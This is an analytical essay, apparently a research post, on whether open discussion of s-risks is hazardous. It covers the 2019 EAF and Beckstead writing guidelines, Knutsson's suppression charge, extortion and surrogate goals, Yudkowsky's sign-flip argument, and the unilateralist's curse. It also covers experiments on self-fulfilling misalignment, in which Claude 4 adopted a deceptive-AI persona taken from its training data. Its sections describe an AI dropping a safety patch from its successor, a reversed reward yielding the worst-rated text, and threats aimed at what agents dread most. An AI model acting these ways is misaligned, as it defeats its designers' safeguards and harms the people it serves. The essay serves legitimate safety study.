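An honesty clause limited these recommendations. The foundation did not ask anyone to lie or distort their views, and it wanted writers to choose honesty when honesty and cooperation could not be reconciled. The clause does little about omission, because a writer can fully follow the first recommendation, say nothing false, and still leave readers unaware that the writer expects the future to be terrible.

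### What Beckstead asked in return

Beckstead asked writers on extinction to acknowledge that even if humanity survives, the future might be bad, and might even contain great suffering. His examples of possible causes included failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single world power with poor principles. He also asked writers not to imply that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a priority, is only about preventing extinction. They should also point out assumptions that a suffering-focused reader might reject, such as that future lives will on average be worth living.

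Beckstead's text encouraged writers to go further and discuss ways of preventing astronomical harms, but only if they felt comfortable with the topic and thought raising it could help, their audience was open to unusual ideas, and they also followed the foundation's guidelines. He put this recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF.

He too told writers to put truth first, but he was more specific. He said they should not treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, discuss hypotheses they found too implausible to be worth discussing, cite work that didn't merit citation, or support proposals they found unpromising.

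Both documents ended with nearly the same passage on violence. People who committed or advocated clear and severe violence were not welcome in the community. The authors also wanted to hear about anyone seriously considering it, but did not propose to expel people for that alone. Beckstead worked out the examples. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause breaks the rule. Stealing a laptop for the same purpose is wrong but falls outside the rule, because nobody gets hurt. An animal activist who injures a guard in self-defence during a break-in is an unclear case.

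### Knutsson's charge of suppression

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, received both documents on 18 July 2019 from Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors. He objected to them and eleven days later asked the institute to remove him from its website. That October, in *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) accused the two organisations of working behind the scenes to suppress pessimistic ideas about ethics and the future.

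Much of Knutsson's evidence concerns funding. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000, and Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. He understood the guidelines to be binding on people whom the foundation employed or funded, although the text uses only the word "encourages". He also reported being told, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines.

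The rest concerns attempts to influence particular pieces of work. A journal had just accepted Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*. It discusses an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering. The objection is that this view implies that we should kill everyone. Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism similarly implies that we should kill everyone if we could replace them with enough happier beings. On 26 July, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter.

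Knutsson gave two more examples. Jonas Vollmer, another EAF director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on a forum if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges also contacted a philosophy professor after Knutsson mentioned the professor's seminar on whether extinction might be good. Knutsson didn't know what Torges had said, and accepted that a warning about extremists would have been fine.

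These incidents show that the foundation tried to apply its guidelines to academics it did not employ, but not that it silenced anyone. Knutsson kept publishing, and a user of the Effective Altruism Forum later recommended his *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, which discusses trade-offs between extinction risks and s-risks, as a perfect fit for a debate week there. Still, an author who was less stubborn or who needed a grant might have changed the title.

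Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had promoted moral views close to the utilitarianism that his paper criticised, so he found it hard to believe that they worried about violent conclusions in general. He suspected that Beckstead wanted to weaken a rival ethical position, and pointed out that the foundation's reading list favoured Beckstead and his colleagues.

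This part of the case is speculative. Beckstead did warn that even his own side could inspire extremism by discussing matters of cosmic importance alongside consequentialism. He suggested citing work on moral uncertainty and on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one person can take it alone. Knutsson wrote that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything he raised and did not attribute malice to anyone at the foundation.

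### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had been explicitly or implicitly conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines. In the *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (Knutsson, 2019), a communications officer replied twice that the funder had nothing to add to its page about the grant. In the *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019), Torges first replied that he couldn't share further information, and then that the foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson published paraphrases of these answers because nobody had given him permission to quote them.

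Neither organisation confirmed or denied that there was a condition. Their silence is weak evidence, since funders and charities often decline to discuss grant negotiations, especially with someone who has just accused them of corruption.

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy described its past feelings about EAF's work as ambivalent, because speculative work on suffering "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise do harm. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar groups to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share, which is also one of the main aims of the guidelines. At the end of 2019, EAF said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and mentioned this grant as an example.

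EAF's s-risk work continued from 2020 under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Knutsson had been unable to find out, among other things, whether Beckstead had taken part in the foundation's side of the project. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), the foundation had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines. The report also describes the guidelines as a commitment, which CLR extended after talking to Open Philanthropy staff.

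So the money and the guidelines were clearly connected. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it wanted careful communication, and it paid an organisation that had promised it. The record does not show that the funder demanded specific wording or made the guidelines a formal condition. It also doesn't show whether the funder was buying silence about a rival view or would support risky work only if people did it responsibly. Either way, a young researcher who hoped for a grant could have found it safer not to argue that the future will be bad.

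### Were the burdens equal?

The foundation defended the two documents as a fair exchange between people with different values. Until 2018 the two camps had collaborated very little, although both worried about AI. Knutsson reports that in the message accompanying the documents, Torges admitted the foundation would now promote pessimism and s-risks less, but said it expected to gain more from influencing widely read texts. The foundation had already given input on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

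In December 2019 the foundation published both sets of guidelines. It conceded that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically. Until then, some readers had thought that only the suffering-focused side had made concessions. One of them welcomed the news of Beckstead's text but, after learning more about it, argued that the trade still looked lopsided. Suffering-focused writers had to give space to arguments against their own ethics, while classical utilitarians gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, which they already agree would be terrible.

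The foundation replied that the two texts made similar requests, since both asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns while representing their own views honestly. It added that balanced arguments would be more persuasive anyway, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The texts themselves allow a comparison:

| | Vollmer and colleagues, for writers on suffering | Beckstead, for writers on extinction |
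|---|---|---|
| Scope | All public communication, including scholarly work | Mainly organisations writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| The future | Preferably don't mention how it could be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could be bad even if humanity survives |
| Ethics | Include some of the best arguments against your view and mention how widely people accept them | Point out assumptions the other side might reject |
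| The other side's work | Consider citing it | Read it |
| Holding back | Reconsider risky texts, circulate some privately, limit vivid descriptions | Discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms only under three conditions |
| Honesty | Takes priority over cooperation | Takes priority over cooperation, with four specific safeguards |
| Violence | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The claim of unequal burdens is mostly right. Beckstead asks people to say more than they otherwise would, while the foundation also asks them to say less. Even the one topic on which Beckstead advised restraint, ways to prevent astronomical harms, was a suffering-focused concern. He does not ask optimists to keep quiet about how good the future could be. The nearest thing to an equal demand is the request to point out contested assumptions, but an author can meet it in a sentence without presenting any argument for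 suffering-focused ethics.

This comparison uses the foundation's September text, which may be milder than the version Torges sent out in July. Knutsson lost access to the July version, and the foundation refused to give it to him. He gathered that the foundation had revised the text after he criticised it, and thought it might have softened the language. The foundation later softened at least one line. In the September summary, it told writers to "discuss practical ways" of reducing s-risks instead of saying how the future could be bad, and in the public version it changed this to "consider discussing".

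Unequal burdens could still be fair if one side's writing were more dangerous. Only someone who expects a bad future has a reason to want everyone killed and not replaced, which is the act the foundation feared most. But someone who believes that an astronomically good future is at stake, and who holds the foundation's second and third beliefs, also has an apparent reason to attack anyone who seems to endanger that future. If the worry is violence in general, both groups needed similar advice, and Beckstead's recommendation to cite work against extremism was a rather light version of it.

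The exchange may have served members of the suffering-focused side who wanted more people working to prevent s-risks, since a few paragraphs in a popular book by Ord might help more than a dozen essays of their own. It looks like a loss for members who wanted to persuade people that suffering matters more than happiness, because they agreed to argue for that less forcefully and the other side did not agree to argue for it.

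The guidelines also left some doubt about what counted as going too far. When asked, the foundation said it still seemed fine to argue publicly for putting fewer resources into preventing extinction. It was more doubtful about advocacy of voluntary extinction, and said whether that was acceptable would depend on framing and context.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk asks of writers now

The foundation had promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR postponed the evaluation by a few months. By the following year's report, the evaluation had been delayed again. CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough assessment.

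Neither of CLR's later reviews, the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* and the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, mentions the guidelines. CLR's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists budgets, plans and reviews but no rules for writers, and it records that EAF closed in 2025. The current *About us* page commits CLR to reducing suffering within a "commonsensical value pluralism" and with a strong focus on cooperation. That keeps the spirit of the third recommendation, but it describes CLR's values and doesn't instruct anyone. The guidelines may have lapsed, or CLR may still apply something like them internally.

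CLR's published work would mostly satisfy the 2019 guidelines. DiGiovanni's introduction to s-risks, which CLR hosts, explains how they might come about, and much of it covers how to prevent them. The *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports on two lines of research, one on the personas that AI models adopt and the other on ways for AI systems to bargain without disastrous conflict. Both are practical in the way the guidelines recommended.

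CLR kept holding back after the public commitment ended, for reasons that seem broader than the original ones. In both 2021 and 2022 it wrote that it considered "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished. It did not explain there what the harm would be. In the 2022 review, CLR also said that careful communication had limited its outreach, and predicted that its community would keep growing slowly without some form of mass outreach within effective altruism.

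These statements are better evidence of self-restraint than the guidelines, which show only what people were asked to do. CLR, the organisation most devoted to s-risks, reported that it had findings it chose not to publish, and gave its reason. How much it withheld for that reason is uncertain, because it also described a good deal of the unpublished work as unfinished or not yet written up. By 2025 CLR was publishing openly on how AI models acquire malicious personas, but much of its research on when interventions might reduce or worsen s-risks remained non-public.

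## Theory: could open discussion make the worst outcomes more likely?

CLR has kept some of its research unpublished because it thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. Describing the worst outcomes in detail might make them more likely in two main ways. An extorter could learn what to threaten, or an AI that contains a precise description of what people dread could begin to pursue it because of a single error.

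### What an extorter needs to know

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrates threats with an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000.

If Bob cares only about his expected wealth, he should pay when he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will otherwise press the button.

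Now suppose Alice finds out that Bob owns a painting he values at $100,000, which she could burn for the same $500. Bob should then pay $1,000 even if he thinks there is only a 2% chance that she means it. The more someone dreads an outcome, the less believable a threat has to be to work. This is a reason to worry about naming what people fear most, because it could help an extorter find threats that might work even when they are hardly credible.

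But besides knowing about the painting, Alice has to be able to reach it, and Bob has to be the kind of person who gives in to threats. If he reliably ignores them, she gains nothing by making one, which is one of the reasons the basilisk fails. Public discussion of s-risks mostly reveals what people care about, which is probably the easiest part for an extorter to work out alone.

### The argument that threats are old news

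*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to people who avoid discussing threats in case they "give an ASI [artificial superintelligence] ideas". It calls the concern well meant but improbable, and gives three arguments for talking openly.

The first argument is that threats against simulated beings would not work on most people. If someone told the president of the United States that 10^50 simulated beings would be tortured for a billion subjective years unless he obeyed, the president would think the person was crazy and ignore the threat. Even a philosopher who took the threat seriously would be easier to influence with threats against their family, career or funding.

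This argument is convincing for human targets. But the s-risk literature also covers conflict between AI systems, and an AI built to protect all sentient beings might take threats against simulated ones very seriously. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* lists simulations run to pose threats among the "at least somewhat plausible" ways simulations could cause a catastrophe. The argument also relies on most people not caring about digital minds. If advocates change that, threats against digital minds will become more effective.

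The second argument is that a superintelligence would not need us to give it ideas. It would understand far more than we do and would have read the whole internet. The idea of threatening people with terrible harm is also not new. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels and dictators threaten people's families today.

I expect a superintelligence to work this out, but human extorters and weaker AI systems might come first, and they have more to learn. From the s-risk literature, they would probably learn specifics, such as which harms a particular AI system would give up the most to avoid and how it decides whether to give in, rather than the general idea of threatening what people love. So this argument is a good defence of discussing s-risks in general, but a much weaker defence of publishing a study of one system's weak points.

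Knowing about a tactic is also different from being inclined to use it. A model that already knows what torture is might still pick up habits from what it reads. Experiments on training data could test whether this happens.

The post's third argument is that more people would make a solution more likely. Its author thinks a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve any complex risk, and that progress on s-risks has not been massive or clear. Even if it had been, the author would not want to rely on the judgement of a few researchers when the stakes are so high.

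That is plausible, but the post gives no evidence that public discussion attracts capable researchers, or that a larger field would have made more progress. It says the expected value calculation favours openness, but gives no numbers for either side.

One commenter replied that the arguments had merit but were not new, and that there were plausible counterarguments. The commenter was unsure whether more openness would be good or bad, and would keep roughly the current level of caution, with a little more on some points and a little less on others. The commenter didn't say what the counterarguments were, so readers can't judge them. There was good reason to leave them out if they involve ways of making threats more effective.

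### A defence that depends on publicity

Research on deflecting threats is a useful test of the third argument. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones, in the hope that extorters will target that goal instead. Suppose Bob could make himself care about a worthless vase exactly as much as he cares about his painting. Alice could then threaten the vase instead. Bob is no harder to extort than before, but if he and Alice misjudge each other and she carries out the threat, only the vase is lost.

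Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language-model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Their example is an agent that cares about stopping people from burning money. An extorter can then threaten to burn money instead of threatening to hurt the person the agent works for.

According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann wrote the first blog post about them in 2017, and Yudkowsky came up with a similar idea independently. It is unclear why Oesterheld didn't publish the 2016 work, so this isn't necessarily a case of harmful secrecy. But the independent discovery suggests that withholding an idea in this area may not keep it from others for long. If people who want to prevent threats can rediscover each other's ideas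 within a year or two, people who want to make threats may be able to do the same.

Surrogate goals also work only if potential extorters know about them. If Alice has never heard about the vase, she will threaten the painting. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as a key obstacle, since the two sides usually will not know exactly how attractive different threats are. Bob therefore has to tell potential extorters what he cares about and convince them that he means it. Someone who kept the whole subject secret from extorters would give up this defence.

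### One sign away from the opposite

The other mechanism doesn't need an extorter. Yudkowsky proposed an AI alignment principle that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be far from any design that would create a hyperexistential risk.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an AI that follows one tries to bring about the outcomes with the highest numbers. Let V be a utility function that captures human values perfectly. An AI that maximizes V differs by only a minus sign from one that maximizes −V, which would rank every outcome in the opposite order and seek out whatever people consider worst. V also creates an extortion problem, because the most effective threat against the AI is the outcome V ranks lowest.

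Yudkowsky considered fixing this by adding a second function, W, under which the worst possible outcome is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. The AI would then follow U = V + W. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extorter would also threaten to write the string rather than to hurt anyone, so W is effectively a surrogate goal, though he didn't call it one.

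With some made-up numbers, the designs compare like this:

| Outcome | V | U = V + W | Nothing ranks below death |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone is dead and the universe is full of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vast suffering | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Everyone is dead and the universe is full of marked paper | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| **What the AI seeks if the sign flips** | Vast suffering | Marked paper | Any outcome in which people don't flourish |

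Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail because the AI would want to remove it. The only reason anyone would have to cover the universe in marked paper is that the AI's utility function treats this as a disaster. An AI that can design its successor would notice this and leave W out of the successor's utility function.

That incentive is strong with the values in the table. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the successor's sign will flip. If the successor keeps W, a flip leads to marked paper, for an expected loss of 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. If it drops W, a flip leads to vast suffering, for an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. Dropping W therefore makes the expected loss under U a thousand times smaller. The AI would expose us to the outcome we most wanted to avoid while correctly following its instructions.

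The next idea was to fix the patch by having W single out some event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Removing W from the successor would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. The designers would then have to give W enough weight to attract a reversed AI or an extorter, but not so much that a normal AI neglects everything else to prevent a trivial event.

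Even a stable version of W would protect against only some errors. If the sign of V flips before it is added to W, the AI follows −V + W. In the table, vast suffering then scores 1,000 and marked paper still scores −1,000,000, so the AI pursues suffering.

### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky instead preferred that early systems not represent the worst outcomes at all. He had in mind a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs for its operators and avoids affecting the world in ways they haven't approved. Such a system could avoid doing harm without containing a description of the worst harms. If the sign of its goals flipped, nothing in them would pick out a fate worse than death.

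He didn't think designers could get the same distance from ordinary extinction. He argued that anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it, so the best we can do is prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Similarly, we don't worry that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34. But because hyperexistential catastrophes are much narrower targets, designers may be able to stay well away from them.

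The last column of the table also shows a drawback. Death and vast suffering both score 0, so an AI that works correctly has no reason to prefer one to the other. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that if the AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would have no reason to avoid the worse one. Nor would it have a reason to prefer a severely ill patient's death to continued suffering, even if the patient begged to die. Whether the proposal is worthwhile depends on which is more likely, a sign error or a situation in which the AI has to choose between two terrible outcomes. An AI that only does small, approved jobs should rarely face that choice, but one that negotiates with hostile AIs might face it often.

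Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because values are mostly comparisons. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, the AI has to compare that with not eating one, and to find out whether they value freedom from pain, it has to compare that with pain. The commenter asked whether the AI was supposed to avoid producing this information or just storing it.

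Yudkowsky had accepted much of this, and concluded that early systems should not try to learn human values in general. He thought a narrower kind of learning might be acceptable. People labeling examples for the AI could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. This would teach the AI that people prefer flourishing to death, but not that they prefer death to torture.

This can't keep the information out of a modern language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about torture and hell before anyone labels an example. It could still keep the information out of the model's goals, where a sign error would cause harm, but only if the goals don't refer to what the model has learned. If the goal is to do what people want, a sign error would change it to doing what people don't want, and the model could fill in the details from its training.

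### The sign error of 2019

Something like this has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which people compared samples of a language model's text and researchers trained the model to write what people preferred. In one task, the labelers rewarded "positive and happy" continuations of book passages. Somebody reorganizing the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

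Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, a second term in the training process that stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language in search of higher scores. The model therefore still wrote natural sentences, but training pushed it toward the worst possible ratings. The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

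The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a formula that helps to explain why the output was so fluent. When training works properly, the best possible model produces a continuation y of a passage x with probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β),

where ρ is the original model's probability of writing y, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old habits. In effect, the bug replaced r with −r and left ρ in place. Gibberish remained unlikely because the original model would hardly ever have written it, and among the fluent continuations, the ones people hated most became the most likely.

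The incident supports Yudkowsky by showing that sign errors happen at leading laboratories and that a reversed system can optimize for whatever its designers marked as worst. But the model could only write text, and the researchers could discard it. To cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, a reversed system would need a good description of human values and enough power to act on it, and its developers would have to miss its atrocious behavior until it was too late to stop it. Someone would probably notice early in training, unless the system was already very capable when the error occurred.

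More recent work shows that a system can come to prefer the wrong things without a bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied a reward model, the part of the training process that scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Its preferences then reversed in seven areas the training had not covered. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model they had built the reward model from.

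In the experiment, the reward model changed in two stages. Training on a narrow set of preferences pushed its representations of good and harmful answers closer together, whatever the data contained. Only harmful data then moved the representation of harmful answers to the side that gets a positive score. So good and bad were close together in this model in a fairly literal sense. But the researchers used harmful data on purpose, and a preference for harmful answers is still far from a desire to maximize suffering.

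None of this gives people much reason to avoid discussing s-risks in public. The danger comes from what developers put into an AI's goals, and developers can only keep the worst outcomes out of those goals if someone has told them why they should. Yudkowsky published his principle on an open website. There would be more reason for caution if public writing about terrible outcomes shaped models' goals, and the evidence on that again has to come from the experiments with training data.

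### Who should decide to publish?

When people disagree about whether a text is dangerous, any one of them who thinks it is safe can publish it. Suppose five people have each thought of the same idea about threats, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the probability that the idea is published is about 67%. With 20 people, it is about 99%.

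Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. The problem can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased and the five people are right on average, because the most optimistic of them decides what happens.

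Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one of several people can block something, because the most pessimistic of them decides. Davis (2020) applied this to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any of five reviewers can block a useful post, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the post has a 67% chance of being blocked.

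Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should act on their own judgement less often. For example, they suggested that people could share their reasoning, although that is awkward when the question is whether to share the information at all. The group could also vote, or even let its tallest member decide. That last rule is arbitrary, but it stops the result from depending on whoever is most optimistic.

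People might also correct for the curse without talking to each other. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a sensible person would wonder why nobody else had published. Suppose harmful and useful ideas are equally common, and each of the other four would have published if they had thought the idea was safe. Their silence then means all four judged it harmful. If each judgement is 80% reliable, the chance that the idea is safe, with one judgement for it and four against, is 1 in 65, so it is better to keep quiet.

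But if everyone reasons like this, they all keep quiet whatever they think. Nobody can then learn anything from the others' silence, so each person should go back to trusting their own judgement. The stable outcome is in between, and with these numbers, people who think the idea is safe publish it 44% of the time.

The rules perform very differently:

| Rule for five people, each wrong 20% of the time | A harmful post appears | A useful post never appears |
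|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| Anyone can block | 0.03% | 67% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 37% | 11% |
| The tallest person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 6% |

Letting anyone publish and letting anyone block lead to opposite kinds of mistakes, and voting makes far fewer mistakes overall than either. If harmful and useful posts are equally common, letting anyone block is better than a majority vote only when the damage from a harmful post is more than about 11 times the benefit of a useful one.

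These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If the five learned everything they know about threats from the same mentor, they might all make the same mistakes, and then every rule in the table would fail 20% of the time. A commenter on another post similarly argued that if 90% of a population take their opinions from one guru, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the guru's opinion alone. Few people work on s-risks, and many of them have shared employers and funders, so a vote among them would probably be less reliable than the table suggests.

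### Do people already conform too much?

The post that prompted the guru comment, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done a lot of good. Most people already have strong reasons to conform, such as loyalty, fear of punishment, and the wish for funding or promotion, and a general principle of conformity would add another. The post recommends that advocates of caution point to specific harms instead.

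Bostrom and colleagues conceded much of this. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. They also accepted that if a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle would worsen that bias. But they suspected that we remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and thought that scientists today may be much less deferential than in Galileo's time.

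We can check whether a field already discourages people from acting alone. For s-risks, the 2019 guidelines asked writers to reconsider risky texts, a major funder wanted careful communication, and CLR withheld some of its own research. Someone still willing to publish despite this may well be overconfident, but the field already favoured silence before anyone mentioned the unilateralist's curse. Treating the curse as a further reason for silence would partly double-count that caution.

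Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explained why the curse often matters less in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch problems. The curse matters most where society has no such safeguards. Armstrong thought this was true of unlikely disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. Publishing is also harder to reverse than passing on a drug candidate, because nobody can erase an idea from the internet.

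The commenter on *ASI Already Knows About Torture* thought the post was itself an example of the curse. They recommended that anyone who doubts a topic is hazardous first talk privately to people who are more worried, find out how opinions are distributed, and consider whether they are just the most optimistic person in the group. They said an author who hadn't done this should take the post down until they had. The author replied that they had already spoken to several people privately and had heard nothing that changed their mind.

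That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Bostrom and colleagues summed up one version of their advice as "comply in action, defy in thought". On that view, the author could remain unconvinced but also needed to ask whether most of the others would have published. The commenter's procedure is also flawed, because consulting mainly the people who are most worried would produce a vote for silence nearly every time. A fair poll would also need to include people who think the subject is harmless, and perhaps people who gave up working on it because they couldn't discuss it.

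### What silence costs

The commenter also argued that when in doubt it is better to wait, since an author can publish later but can't take a publication back. This is true of the text itself, but waiting also has downsides that are hard to reverse. Researchers choose other careers, and developers settle on designs without having heard about the risk. CLR itself predicted that its community would grow slowly without wider outreach.

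Avoiding open discussion also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Because the sample is small, the statistical upper limit for the true share of papers that cite such a check is about 28%. Still, if other people rarely check published work, they will check private documents about s-risks even less often. An error in a private argument for secrecy is especially likely to survive, because the people who would most like to refute it are not allowed to read it.

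Research on biological and chemical weapons has a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), information hazards and legal limits make it hard to find out how much AI helps people build such weapons. Much of the relevant data is classified, and researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as whether a model can help someone make a medicine. This lack of evidence adds to already large uncertainty about the size of the risk. Secrecy in that field keeps weapon recipes from people who could use them to kill, a stronger justification than anyone has given in public for secrecy about s-risks.

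Secrecy also distorts the debate about secrecy. As the commenter pointed out, debating whether something is hazardous usually involves discussing it, so people who favour caution will leave out their best examples. Anyone who reads only the public debate will therefore find the case for openness stronger than it is. Members of a private group can instead overestimate the case for caution, because they hear alarming arguments that outsiders have had no chance to criticise.

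One way to reduce both problems is to let trusted outsiders see the evidence. Navaie proposes several levels of disclosure between full publication and complete secrecy. A committee would rule on requests to withhold hazardous information, and each exception would be recorded. For s-risks, a panel that included sceptics could read the private arguments and, without repeating them, report whether they had changed any member's mind. The panel could make mistakes too, but the public would at least learn whether the case for silence persuades people who didn't already believe it.

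### What would tip the balance

People often argue that because the outcomes are so terrible, even a tiny chance that discussion makes them more likely is a good reason for silence. But preventing those outcomes is also the main reason for discussion. Suppose open discussion makes catastrophic threats more common by a fraction a, and that the defences it produces reduce the chance that someone carries out such a threat by a fraction b. Discussion lowers the overall risk if

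(1 + a) × (1 − b) < 1.

To avoid raising the overall risk of disaster, discussion that makes threats 5% more common has to make each one about 4.8% less likely to end in disaster, and discussion that makes them 50% more common has to make each one 33% less likely. The amount of suffering at stake doesn't change these figures because it is the same on both sides of the comparison. It would settle the question only if discussion had no benefits, which is what Yudkowsky assumed when he defended the basilisk ban.

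The size of a depends mainly on who would make the threats. It is probably close to zero for a superintelligence and larger for human criminals or AI systems of moderate ability. It would be larger still if investigators ever found that an extorter had taken a method from the s-risk literature.

For b, the important question is whether public research leads to defences that developers use. Surrogate goals are a good case to watch. If companies build them into AI agents and failed negotiations then do less damage to those agents, openness will have been worth its risks. The case for openness will be weaker if another ten years of papers produce nothing that works outside an experiment.

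The level of detail affects both numbers. Explaining that AI systems might threaten each other, or that a sign error could be disastrous, gives an extorter very little information and may help many engineers. I think openness is clearly better there. A detailed account of which threats a particular company's AI gives in to is much more useful to an extorter, and the few people who can fix that system need it most. A private report would give them nearly all of the benefit.

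## Model experiments: what happens when AI is trained on text about bad AI

Besides giving ideas to people who make threats, writing about terrible outcomes might change AI systems themselves. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it about AI. Its developer then has it play the part of an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training text lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and behave accordingly.

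Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called for experiments on self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). The idea doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. A model could pick up habits from fiction as easily as from a research paper, including from a film script about a murderous computer like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

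Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes early evidence. Researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from a research paper, probably because its training data included transcripts from that research.

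Turner still called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical". He noted that the misbehaviour of current models looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. But those people may simply have predicted well, or researchers may mostly find the behaviour they look for. Testing whether the online writing causes the misbehaviour requires varying it in the training data.

### The 2026 pretraining experiment

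Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this in the first controlled study of the question. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the main difference between the models was what that text said about AI:

- **Ordinary text.** Web pages, including whatever people had written about AI.
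- **Filtered text.** The same, minus any document that mentioned HAL 9000, MIRI or OpenAI, for example, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter caught 9.3% of the main training text.
- **Bad AI added.** Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves.
- **Good AI added.** Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces the same temptations and behaves well.

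Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents, which imitated research papers, news articles, film summaries and science fiction.

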